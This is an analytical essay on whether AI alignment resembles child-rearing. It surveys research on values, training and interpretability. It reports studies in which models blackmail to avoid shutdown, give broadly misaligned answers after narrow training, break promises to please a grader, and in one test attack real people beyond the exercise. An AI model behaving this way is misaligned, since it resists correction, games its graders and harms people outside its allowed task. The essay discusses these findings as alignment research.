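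Yudkowsky and Soares answer in a footnote that an AI can imitate a human trait without having it, just as an AI that imitates a drunk person doesn't get drunk. This is true of drunkenness because it is the effect of alcohol on a body, so an actor can imitate it while sober. But anyone who imitates a skill thoroughly enough has that skill. Someone who imitates a chess champion well enough to beat other champions is good at chess, and someone who imitates a French speaker in every conversation speaks French.

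Good character is harder to classify because it includes behaving well when unobserved or powerful. If a system imitated a decent person even then, the people around it would have most of what they wanted, regardless of what, if anything, was happening inside it. An imitation that stopped when no one was watching would be only an act. The footnote's claim that a good imitation in familiar situations proves little is therefore correct, but it doesn't show that the trait is missing.

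Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who draws on neuroscience, gives an example that makes the difference testable. A child says "I'm hungry" when the child is hungry. A network that has only learned to predict speech will produce the same words when a person in that position would probably be hungry, regardless of its own state. A model may likewise write "I care about you" wherever a kind person would. To find out whether the model cares, an experimenter needs a situation in which caring and sounding caring lead to different actions, such as one where helping someone would lower the model's score and nobody seems to be watching. Researchers have run such tests on trained models, with mixed results.

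### Upbringing as evidence about values

The alignment researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argued in 2022 that their colleagues were neglecting humans as an example of how minds come to care about things. Some of those colleagues had spent years on questions such as how to make an idealised program want to produce diamonds. Turner and Pope pointed out that some people already want diamonds, and many more care about their friends or their dogs. There must be a true explanation of how these people came to care, so a researcher can look for it knowing that it exists.

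Turner and Pope doubted that evolution had written human values directly into the genome. No gene can describe a particular person's sister, for example. They thought it more likely that genes supply a learning process and some fairly crude rewards, from which people develop attachments to particular people and things over a lifetime. If so, the same process might work in other systems that learn. They expected the first human-level AI to form its values more like a growing person than like the idealised programs that theorists had studied.

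Critics replied that people behave well towards each other partly because they have similar amounts of power. Most people treat animals much worse than their neighbours, and someone who had grown up able to crush any opponent might not be kind to anybody. Supporters answered that some people give up meat for the animals' sake, and that most parents are devoted to babies who have no power over them. An engineer could try to copy those cases instead of the average. Specifying the most caring person in a thousand takes only about ten yes-or-no choices, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Supporters also compare the problem to flight, since the principles that keep birds in the air also work for aircraft that can lift a ton, which no bird can do.

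The comparison with flight is a good one, but aircraft designers had to find out which features of a wing produce lift, not just how to raise birds. Turner and Pope wanted a similar account of how values form, one that would let them change the process and get a different value, and Turner admitted that he could fill in only parts of it. They defend the relevance of child-rearing to AI, but not line 5, the conclusion that makers need no detailed theory.

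Byrnes reaches a similar position from neuroscience. *Intro to brain-like AGI safety: Two paths forward* proposes that a future AI that learns the way a human brain does would develop good values if it had suitable innate social drives and suitable life experience, but not from experience without those drives. People sometimes raise wolves or chimpanzees from birth in their families, and some of these attempts have ended in terrible injuries. In another discussion, Byrnes imagined that a robot running a chess program, if given a loving home, would wander round the house until it found a chessboard and then play against itself for ten years.

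On this view, somebody has to work out how human drives operate and then write something similar into the AI. Byrnes thinks these drives depend largely on circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem. He also thinks that compassion for friends and pleasure in other people's misfortunes come from separate circuits, so a designer might be able to improve on the human drives by strengthening one and switching off the other. He expects side effects and warns that some good and bad drives may be impossible to separate.

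Byrnes distinguishes two ways to argue that such an AI would be safe. If it were within the normal human range in every respect, its makers could look at how people behave and expect the same. He considers this argument easy and reliable, but thinks it will never apply, because the AI won't grow up in a human body among other people and its drives will be imperfect copies of human ones. Its makers would therefore need the second argument, which has to explain how drives and experience combine to produce moral feelings. He says that would take a textbook that nobody has written. This is probably the clearest statement of what premise 4 requires. Engineers can be excused for lacking a theory, as parents are, only if the AI is human in every way that affects character.

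Byrnes has since described two drives he thinks matter most. One makes other people's happiness pleasant and their suffering unpleasant. The other makes it pleasant to have people think well of you, and it can develop into pride in being honest even when alone. The first by itself might lead a very powerful AI to keep everyone permanently drugged and blissful, and the second might fade once such an AI had no chance of getting caught. Byrnes thinks the right kind of pride could survive great power but won't do so automatically.

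He thinks the childhood environment matters less. Because a brain-like AI would keep learning, he compares it to children who move to a distant city and adopt whatever habits suit them there, much as Judith Rich Harris would have predicted. He starts by assuming that the AI's makers should mostly forget about its childhood. But he adds that people from different cultures end up with different moral views, and that an AI might do something irreversible before it outgrew its early training.

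Byrnes's argument applies less directly to today's language models, which first learn to imitate people and may acquire some human responses that way. A developer who relies on this still has to check which responses the training produced.

### Care, and who gives it

Alison Gopnik thinks people have always faced an alignment problem with their children, and she describes caregiving as a neglected kind of intelligence. Most theories of morality treat people as independent agents who bargain with each other, which doesn't describe a father looking after a helpless baby. Gopnik says carers extend their own interests to include those of the person they care for, and try to turn someone who can't make decisions into someone who can. Grandparents, babysitters and teachers also provide this care.

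She counts it as a success when children form their own goals, even if they reject some of their parents' values, because each generation has to live in a changed world. She thinks a truly intelligent machine would need the same freedom, and that its makers would have to care for it and not just use it. Most developers have a different aim. Parents can accept a son who rejects their politics, since he will have one vote and will still share most human concerns. A developer who gave the same freedom to a system more capable than any person would take a much larger risk.

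Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* imagines what such care would involve. Its characters spend years bringing up "digients", digital creatures that learn through play, conversation and trips into the physical world in a robot body. One of the caretakers, Ana, says that common sense takes twenty years to acquire because experience is "algorithmically incompressible". The philosopher Catherine Stinson uses the story to criticise present methods in *Raising an AI Teenager*. She compares machine learning to an old-fashioned schoolroom where the teacher asks questions and punishes wrong answers, and argues that real understanding requires the kind of experience children get from handling things and being with people.

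Ana was wrong about many kinds of competence, since language models have acquired a great deal of common sense without bodies and in much less than twenty years. She could still be right about character, which people seem to develop partly by living with the consequences of what they do.

Stinson's boldest suggestion is that people should consider trusting AI instead of controlling it once it reaches its "teenage" years, provided they have brought it up well. She doubts that a superintelligent system would be as dangerous as others fear, because it would need people to maintain its servers and power supply, and would have to understand their values to get their cooperation. But it could understand those values without sharing them, as a successful fraudster does. The story is also limited as evidence, because its author decides how the digients respond to affection. Even in the story, a company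 designs the digients to be lovable before their caretakers start raising them.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, compares AI to the parent rather than the child. Rogelberg's *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’* (2025) reports a talk Hinton gave in Las Vegas that August. Hinton expects any capable AI that acts on its own to want to stay alive and gain more control. The only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby", so he wants developers to give AI systems maternal instincts towards people. He thinks most such systems would choose to keep those instincts, because without them they might let people die.

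In the argument from parenting, the developer is the parent, whereas in Hinton's proposal the AI is. A baby's crying works because evolution has given most mothers brains and hormones that make them respond. Hinton's model therefore depends on inherited machinery at least as much as Yudkowsky's objection does, and somebody would have to build that machinery into an AI. Entrepreneur reports that Hinton said he didn't know how to do this technically, though he urged researchers to work on it.

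Hinton was still making the case for maternal AI in 2026. At a conference in Toronto he called it "the best I can do here, so far", according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother*, and added that only caring AIs could protect people from rogue ones. Zenodelic says it can build maternal care into a model by giving it a map of its "self" with strong attachments to human welfare and user safety. The company offers the method for testing, but its announcement includes no test results. Writing down that a system should care about people might not make it do so.

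Hinton's proposal also gives up the ability to replace the AI. He prefers AI mothers to AI assistants because, as TechCentral.ie (2026) quotes him, "you can't fire your mother". That is an advantage only if the maternal instinct works. A baby can get its mother to feed it, but some mothers are neglectful, and the baby can't choose another. Hinton argues that a caring AI would want to stay caring, but by the same reasoning an AI with bad aims would want to keep them.

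### Parent and developer compared

The comparison with parenting depends on who counts as the AI's maker. The computer scientist De Kai argues in his book *Raising AI* that ordinary users are the parents, since AI copies them. *Raising AI by Lowering Expectations*, a review of the book, objects that users don't control the system's early environment and can't change how it works for everyone else. The reviewer compares research scientists to evolution, because they determine what kinds of minds are possible, and the engineers who train a model to its early parents. Companies that deploy the model are later parents, users are the neighbourhood, and regulators are like child protection services. One company often does the research, training and deployment, so this section treats all three as the developer's work.

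| | Parent | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery | Shares nearly all of it with the child | Designs some of it and gets the rest from training |
| Attempts | A few children, with no second tries | Many versions, with the option of going back |
| Time needed | About 20 years | Months |
| Copies | One of each child | Possibly millions of each model |
| Learner's strength | Weak for years | Highly capable before it learns how to behave |
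| Correction by others | Relatives, friends, schools and courts | Mostly through the developer |
| Worst single failure | Usually harms a few people | Could harm a great many |
| Access to the mind | Words and behaviour | Words, behaviour and all internals |

Parents can draw on their own experience to understand a child. A father can guess why his daughter is afraid of the dark because he was once afraid of it himself. A developer can't use personal experience to understand a model in this way, except where the model has picked up human responses from text.

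Language models are trained on far more language than children hear, which suggests that the two learn very differently. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 250,000 years to read them. A child has usually heard fewer than 100 million words by age 13. A model apparently has to learn from a huge amount of text much of what a child gets from biological inheritance and a small amount of experience.

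Copying changes the risk even when the odds of success are the same. If one upbringing in a hundred produced someone who would abuse great power, about 10,000 of a million adults raised separately would do so, and the other 990,000 could restrain them. If a developer trained one model with the same odds and ran a million copies, there would be a 99% chance that none of the copies would abuse power and a 1% chance that they all would. The expected number of abusers is 10,000 in both cases, but if every copy would abuse power, there may be nobody left to restrain them.

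Children also learn restraint while they are weak. A three-year-old who hits his father does little damage, and he has more than ten years to lose the habit before he is strong enough to injure him. A language model has no such period, because pre-training gives it most of its knowledge before post-training teaches it how to behave. A developer can keep the model on an isolated computer in the meantime, but then the developer learns nothing about how the model would behave with real power.

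Parents don't have to get everything right, because other people also correct their children. A boy who lies to his friends loses some of them, and if he later steals he may go to prison. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, note that the social norms and institutions that constrain people still don't constrain AI systems, and that these systems act too fast, too widely and too opaquely for people to supervise them easily. A chatbot that lies to a user doesn't lose a friend, but the user can complain, and the developer can then retrain the model and replace every copy at once, while a society has to deal with its liars one by one. This works only if somebody notices the lie and the developer still controls the system. Losing that control could be the worst failure, and nobody could correct it.

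Other differences favour the developer. A developer can give a model exactly the same conversation a thousand times, change one word and compare the answers, whereas a mother can't replay a tantrum to see whether a softer voice would have helped. If a week of training makes the model worse, its developer can go back to the version saved before that week. Developers can also choose everything a model reads, which parents can't do for a child.

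AI developers can also run controlled trials of upbringing. The Bucharest researchers had only 136 children to assign, had no say in where the children lived afterwards, and had to wait for the last results until the children were in their late teens. An AI company can train dozens of small models on different material and compare them within weeks. Developers can therefore find regularities much faster than parents can, although these may not hold for larger models or new situations.

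Finally, a developer can record every number a model computes while producing an answer, whereas a parent who suspects a lie can judge only by the child's face and story. But the numbers are much harder to read than a face, and a developer who can't interpret them may know less about the model than the parent knows about the child.

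## How well training shapes an AI's values

In December 2008 Yudkowsky, who had already argued against raising an AI like a child, attacked the broader hope of building an intelligent machine without understanding intelligence. *seq rerun artificial mysterious intelligence*, a later thread on the forum LessWrong, summarises his post, "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence". He thought this hope was a common mistake, and that real progress required people to understand what they were trying to make. One reader replied that machine learning regularly produced algorithms that people didn't understand but that worked better than the alternatives.

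Engineers can build a capable AI without understanding how it works. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of algebraic computation that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes the proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The same month, the evaluator METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models complete about half of some software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. The engineers who built such models knew many regularities, such as how much a network improves with more data and computing power, but had no mechanistic theory of how the trained networks work.

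No comparable evidence has settled whether developers can produce good character in the same way. They have learned a good deal about which kinds of training improve a model's behaviour, and some of the results have surprised them.

### Explaining the rules

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a long document about how their models should behave. These documents are the closest thing in AI training to a parent's moral teaching.

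Anthropic published the current version of Claude's constitution in January 2026 and uses it in training. It includes a few absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on helping anyone make biological weapons, but most of it explains what Anthropic wants and why. For example, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to correct it. Anthropic's reason is that training is imperfect, so a model could end up with bad values without knowing it, and people would then need to notice and fix the problem.

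Anthropic also explains why it usually prefers judgement to rules. If training taught Claude to recommend professional help whenever a conversation became emotional, even when this didn't help the person, Claude might learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the people it talks to. It might then behave that way in other conversations too.

OpenAI moved in the same direction on 29 October 2026, when it reorganised its Model Spec around five values. According to its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the foundation is faithfulness to human intent, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. The other four are harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI dropped much of its detailed guidance on style because more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. It is also exploring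 ways to teach models why the principles matter.

Many parents also give their children reasons. In 1967 the psychologists Martin Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein found that American twelve-year-olds whose parents explained how misbehaviour affects other people tended to have a more developed conscience than those whose parents relied on threats and force. This was a correlation, and a language model might lack whatever makes explanations work on a child. Developers therefore had to test explanations on models.

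### Refusals, advice and stories

In 2025 Anthropic tested AI models in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model working for a company learns from the company's email that a man is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time, according to *Teaching Claude why*, a post by Anthropic.

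Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause in *Teaching Claude Why*, the longer technical account. Nearly all the safety training for that generation of models had consisted of ordinary chats, which had been enough while people mainly used the models for chatting. Now the models had tools and a job to do. The researchers think that in this unfamiliar situation the models fell back on what they had learned in pre-training about how AIs behave, much of it from science fiction. In support of this, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Anthropic had in effect made the same mistake as the bridge designers, relying on a method outside the conditions in which it had worked.

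Kutasov and colleagues then tried different training material. The most obvious kind was thousands of cases like the tests, in which the model had an unethical way to achieve its goal and didn't take it. In another set of conversations, the user faced a dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice. The third kind was written to resemble ordinary pre-training text. It included documents about the constitution and short stories, not about blackmail, in which AIs behave well.

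| Training material | Misbehaviour in the tests | Separate audits |
|---|---|---|
| Cases like the tests | 22% → 15%, or about 1% with reasons and more examples | Little or no improvement |
| Advice to users | 22% → about 1% | Best overall result |
| Documents and stories | 65% → 19% (blackmail only) | Improved |

The audits were automated checks for a wider range of misconduct. The third row comes from a different experiment with a different starting point, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with the others.

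Training the model on thousands of examples of refusals had surprisingly little effect, even on nearly identical cases. When the examples also included the model's ethical reasons, the rate of misbehavior fell to 3%, and with almost three times as much material it fell to about 1%. Training on advice worked as well with only a twenty-eighth as much text, but the quality of the advice mattered a great deal. A Claude model had rewritten each answer to fit the constitution more closely, and without that step the rate was 19%.

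Training a model on cases like the tests also makes the tests a less reliable guide to how it behaves elsewhere. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and it then almost never resorted to blackmail in tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model trained with the newer methods. The blackmail test alone would not have revealed this difference.

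The benefit of the documents and stories lasted through reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior an automatic grader scores highly. Kutasov and colleagues also found that documents taught the constitution better than chats with the same content, but they don't fully understand why. They acknowledge that such gaps make it harder to predict how the methods will behave in new settings. Their knowledge of these regularities is useful, but Anthropic wrote the constitution, the training material and the audits, and nobody can audit every situation.

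### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues reported the best-known example of training with surprising effects. They trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which it answered requests for code with code that had security flaws, without warning the user. When they then asked it about other things, it sometimes praised dictators, recommended crimes or said that AIs should enslave people. It gave such answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected and 6% of the time on a set of 48 they had fixed in advance.

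In a second version of the training data, the user asked for the same flawed code for a computer security class. The broad misconduct almost disappeared. The code alone therefore can't explain the misconduct. What the code implies about its author seems to matter.

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect by accident. Before publishing, they gave other researchers a list of possible results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked them to rate how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results very surprising. So people who knew a great deal about training had failed to foresee a large effect of a simple experiment.

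Many teams have since reproduced the effect with other material, including bad medical advice. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, a 2026 study, cites a rate of about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, so better models are not necessarily less vulnerable. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) mentions an odder case with harmless training data. Betley and colleagues trained a model on outdated bird names, and it began to answer unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century.

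One explanation for why narrow training spreads so far is that a model learns to play many characters during pre-training. The easiest way for it to produce treacherous code may be to become a character who would write it, and such a character also gives treacherous answers to other questions. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced the internal features involved to web pages about villains and domination. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the question as still open, and notes that the measured rate of misalignment can change a lot when a different judge scores the same answers.

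Even the contrast between the two versions of the code doesn't always appear. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, repeated the training on a smaller open model. Models trained on the flawed code gave bad answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the classroom version did so 4.5 to 8.0% of the time. Others object that such experiments exaggerate the danger, because developers never train a model only on bad code. That is a fair point about the rates, but a company could easily have a small amount of bad material in a large training set without knowing it, and it would want to be able to predict the effect.

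Some prediction has become possible. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five open models to give unsafe advice on one subject and measured how often they also gave it on another. Let *p*in be the rate on the training subject and *p*out the rate on the other. The two rates were approximately related by

Φ⁻¹(*p*out) = *α* + *β*Φ⁻¹(*p*in),

where Φ⁻¹ turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The slope *β* measures how strongly the behaviour spreads. If *α* were −0.5 and *β* were 0.5, a model that gave unsafe medical advice half the time would give unsafe advice on home repairs 31% of the time. Raising the first rate to 84% would raise the second to 50%.

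For medical advice and home repairs, a single line closely fitted the results of all the models (*R*² = 0.97). Changing the usual training settings moved a model along the line without changing its slope much. The slope changed when the researchers trained only a few of the network's layers, the stages through which it processes an input. It was 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three. A developer could therefore teach a behaviour on one subject and limit how far it spreads to others.

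Somebody could use this regularity, but like others of its kind, it may not hold in new cases. Predictions were less accurate for models left out when fitting the line, with a median *R*² of 0.67 for unsafe advice. One model had a slope of 0.16 on a pair of subjects where the others ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained models to flatter people instead of giving unsafe advice, the choice of layers made almost no difference, which they could not have predicted from the results for unsafe advice.

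### Traits that pass through numbers

Parents know that children pick up habits nobody meant to teach them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a language model can also pick up a preference from training data that never mentions it. They told a model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained another copy of the original model on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, this second model answered owls about 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training.

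Misalignment passed from one model to the other in the same way. When the first model had become broadly misaligned through training on flawed code, the second, trained on numbers the first had generated, gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time. This happened even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, and a person reading the training data would have found nothing wrong with it.

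The traits passed mainly between models that had started from the same weights, and some fairly simple mathematics explains why. Suppose the second model has the original weights and the first model's weights differ from them by a small amount *d*. On any input, the first model's outputs then differ from the second's by about *Jd*, where *J* records how much each output changes with each weight. If training reduces the squared difference between the outputs, its first step changes the second model's weights by *s* = *ηJ*ᵀ*Jd*, where *η* is the step size. The overlap between this step and *d* is

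*d* · *s* = *η*‖*Jd*‖² ≥ 0.

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the second model away from the first. It usually brings the two closer, whatever the inputs are about. If the models started from different weights, they would have different versions of *J*, and the argument would fail.

Cloud and colleagues proved a more general form of this result, but apparently nobody had predicted the outcome of the owl experiment, although earlier work had hinted at it. In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google trained one network to imitate another's judgements of handwritten digits. The imitating network was never shown a 3, yet it could still recognise most 3s. Its training data did include how far each digit resembled a 3, though, which is much more informative about 3s than a list of numbers is about owls.

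The calculation gives only the direction of the change, not its size, and in practice the effect may be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied it mainly in two small open models. It appeared when they used LoRA, a method that takes less computing because it trains only a small add-on to the weights, but not when they adjusted all the weights. It also depended on the wording around the question. In one experiment, a model's chance of mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when the test began with the same standard instructions as the training, but only to 12.9% without them. They couldn't check why the effect is so reliable in OpenAI's models, because the company doesn't publish the details of its training service.

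The issue matters because developers now have AI models write much of the material they train on. Claude models wrote the advice that worked well in Anthropic's experiments. Kutasov and colleagues chose Sonnet 4 over the more capable Opus 4 to write it because Opus 4 was more prone to misbehave in the tests.

### Learning to please the grader

In reinforcement learning, a model can score well by doing what its developers want, or by working out what the grader rewards and doing that. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

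Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to separate them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a training run that aimed only at capability, with no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. They then gave both copies a programming task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

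| Version of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

Whether the late version kept its promise depended largely on what it believed the grader wanted. It sometimes noted the conflict in its written reasoning and still sided with the grader. To check the method, the researchers also trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, and the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please.

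These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the figures don't describe any model that OpenAI has released. But Højmark and colleagues worry that safety training might not solve the problem. A model that aims to please its grader can do so by behaving well during safety training, which leaves the training nothing to correct.

Unlike the other two surprises, this one had been predicted. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith described models of this kind in 2023, and related warnings go back at least to 2019. The prediction follows from what training rewards, since pleasing the grader works in every task that has one. Making it didn't require a mechanistic theory. Biologists can similarly predict that a cuckoo chick will harm its nestmates without knowing anything about its brain. But OpenAI couldn't have used this reasoning to work out how strong the tendency would be or when in training it would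 appear.

### Calling an act harmful and doing it anyway

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could break into a simulated computer network. The model had internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

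In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation for AISI. They brought the model to the point of attacking, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. The model often attacked in situations where, when asked, it said that attacking would harm real people. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that adding evidence that the target was real didn't reduce the attacks. The model's reasoning usually included a bad argument that the person was part of the simulation, and it never made the opposite mistake.

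The question itself may have reminded the model of something it otherwise overlooked. Even then, a model that can tell right from wrong can't be trusted to act on that while it is busy with a task. The problem was worst in Mythos 5, though Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies.

Judging whether an act is harmful is a skill, and language models are good at it. In Anthropic's experiments with documents and stories, models that gave better answers about their values also blackmailed less often, which suggested that the answers help predict conduct. But Mythos 5's answers about its values did not always match its conduct.

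Children, too, can know what is right without doing it. In the 1920s the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal when they thought nobody would know. The children's scores on tests of moral knowledge were a poor guide to what they did, and a child who cheated in one situation was only somewhat more likely to cheat in another. So the argument from parenting can't rest on the assumption that a good upbringing makes children honest in every situation. Much of their decency as adults may depend on circumstances, including the risk of getting caught.

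### Whether the regularities will hold

On a hopeful reading, developers are doing what the Cornish engineers did, and doing it quickly. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* makes a similar comparison with steam engines. Developers discovered that models trained only on chats might misbehave when given a job, and within about a year they had methods that helped. They have also used the classroom version of the flawed-code experiment. If training examples contain bad behaviour, developers can add an instruction that asks for it, so that the model learns to follow the instruction instead of becoming a bad character. Højmark and colleagues report that this "inoculation" partly works.

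Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team was less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This judgement comes from inside the company that published "Teaching Claude Why".

The two assessments are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the obvious kind of training generalised badly, and they reached better kinds by trying many variants of the material and comparing the results. That is a sensible way to search, but some variants that do best on an audit will do so partly by luck. The more often a developer uses the same audit to choose between methods, the less its results show about behaviour in other situations. Anthropic says it has used the new methods on every production model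 since Opus 4.5. Mythos 5 came later and presumably had similar training, yet it attacked real people in a setting unlike the blackmail tests.

Lindsey's judgement therefore seems safer to act on when a model will work unsupervised in untested conditions. Developers still have no measure of a model's character as reliable as the Cornish engineers' coal figures. They do have audits, but a model that has learned to behave in whatever way its grader rewards may do the same in an audit.

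## What understanding an AI's internals adds

A developer who can't rely on audits of a model's behaviour can also examine the network itself. Researchers disagree about how much of its inner workings anyone needs to understand. Some think only a mechanistic theory could justify trusting a very capable AI. Others expect partial tools to be enough, or expect understanding to come from ordinary engineering.

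### The mock dictator

Early AI researchers tried to work out how thinking works and mostly failed, and their successors did better by training ever larger networks. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, argued in 2023 that the prospects for aligning an AI smarter than people are poor without a science of artificial minds, and he described three obstacles.

The first is a problem with his own remedy. He expects that anyone who finds out how a network produces its answers will find a mess of coincidences and shortcuts, and that tidying it up will make the network more capable before it makes it safer. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* offers some evidence for this, listing cases where looking inside networks led to better ones. For example, researchers discovered that language models contain "induction heads", which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict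 that the same thing will follow it. This led to improvements in another type of network. But the essay was answering sceptics who see little sign that such research has contributed to AI's big advances, and its examples are mostly improvements to particular designs. One reader of Soares's post also objected that understanding how a network will generalise may not require understanding it well enough to rebuild it more efficiently.

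The second obstacle is that people without a theory can't tell real solutions from sham ones. Suppose a government decides which companies may build more powerful systems. One company says its model rarely uses bad language, another says its tests show the model can't yet deceive people, and a third plans to have AIs report on each other. Soares thinks officials couldn't tell which would work. They would be better off if several teams had rival theories and had shown what those theories could do, for instance by predicting strange failures before anyone saw them. Researchers are far from this, since the effects of the flawed-code experiment greatly surprised even experts on training.

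The third obstacle is that a theory has to work on the first occasion that matters. Soares imagines a country considering making a man called Bob its dictator. It could first make him mock dictator of a town and watch whether he abuses the position. But the townspeople can still beat him up or take the job away, so his good behaviour is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. An AI under test is in a similar position as long as its developers can switch it off, so the rule of three doesn't apply.

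With a good theory, researchers might work out what state the AI's mind would enter if it had real power, and then reproduce that state in a laboratory. But they would still be trusting a theory nobody had tested in the real situation. Soares compares such a theory to Newton's mechanics, which worked extremely well for planets but would misdirect a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light. The signs that Newton's theory was wrong were tiny. Mercury's orbit, for example, turned about 43 arcseconds (roughly a hundredth of a degree) more per century than the theory predicted. Soares therefore doesn't claim that a theory would make the first attempt safe. He recommends that people stop building such systems and look for another way to a good future.

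Another reader applied this to trust between people. Everyone is born into a world where others already hold power, so we know that most people care about each other even though we don't know why. No AI has such a record, whereas Bob's country could at least look at how other dictators turned out.

### Aiming at the moon

Yudkowsky defended theoretical work in *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), a dialogue set in a world that builds rockets but hasn't discovered Newton's laws. Alfonso thinks engineers can reach the moon by pointing a rocket at it and correcting the course along the way. Beth, who works at a mathematical institute, says nobody would know where to point it even if the Earth were a perfect sphere with no wind. Her colleagues are studying how fast they would have to fire a cannonball for it to circle the Earth without landing. Alfonso doesn't see the use of this, since nobody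 wants to send a cannonball round in circles.

Readers who know Newton's laws can do Beth's calculation. Something moving at speed *v* in a circle of radius *r* accelerates towards the centre at *v*²/*r*. The ball stays at the same height if this equals *g*, the acceleration of a falling object, so

*v* = √(*gr*) ≈ √(9.8 × 6,370,000) ≈ 7,900 metres per second.

Newton imagined a cannon that could fire a ball fast enough to orbit the Earth. No one would build it, but engineers use the same laws to aim a rocket at the moon. Yudkowsky used this analogy to defend research on idealised AI systems, which critics thought had too little to do with real ones. He argued that researchers who can't solve a simplified problem are still confused about the real one, just as engineers who don't know how to aim a rocket won't be helped by more powerful engines.

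The dialogue works partly because readers know that a short theory of motion exists, but there may be no short theory of minds. One critic of this approach compares a language model to Microsoft Office, which has hundreds of millions of lines of code because its users want to do so many things. A network that predicts all kinds of human writing may likewise need a huge number of special cases, in which case a full explanation would be nearly as long as the network itself.

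Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, on their book's website, that minds show regularities which somebody could in principle explain. For example, some people with amnesia tell the same joke word for word each time a nurse comes in, so some repeatable process must be producing it. They also remark that your mother can predict your behaviour better than the best formal models of the brain can, by which they mean that human psychology has structure that science hasn't yet made explicit. The example also supports the argument from parenting, because everyday mindreading currently works better than mechanistic theory. They admit that ChatGPT might stay hard to understand even after decades of study.

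### Starting from existing methods

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano began from the opposite assumption in *Prosaic AI alignment* (2016). He thought people might build very powerful AI by scaling up known methods, without learning anything fundamental about intelligence, and asked what alignment researchers should do in that case. They could start immediately, because they would already know roughly what the system would look like and could test their ideas on existing networks. If they found that such systems were impossible to align, developers would have a reason to agree not to build them.

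Ten years later, Christiano's guess about capability looks right. But he also wanted alignment methods that would keep working as networks grew, and good reasons to believe that they would. He didn't argue that alignment would be easy or require no understanding. His essay supports working without a general theory of intelligence, but a developer might still need to know a good deal about a particular trained network.

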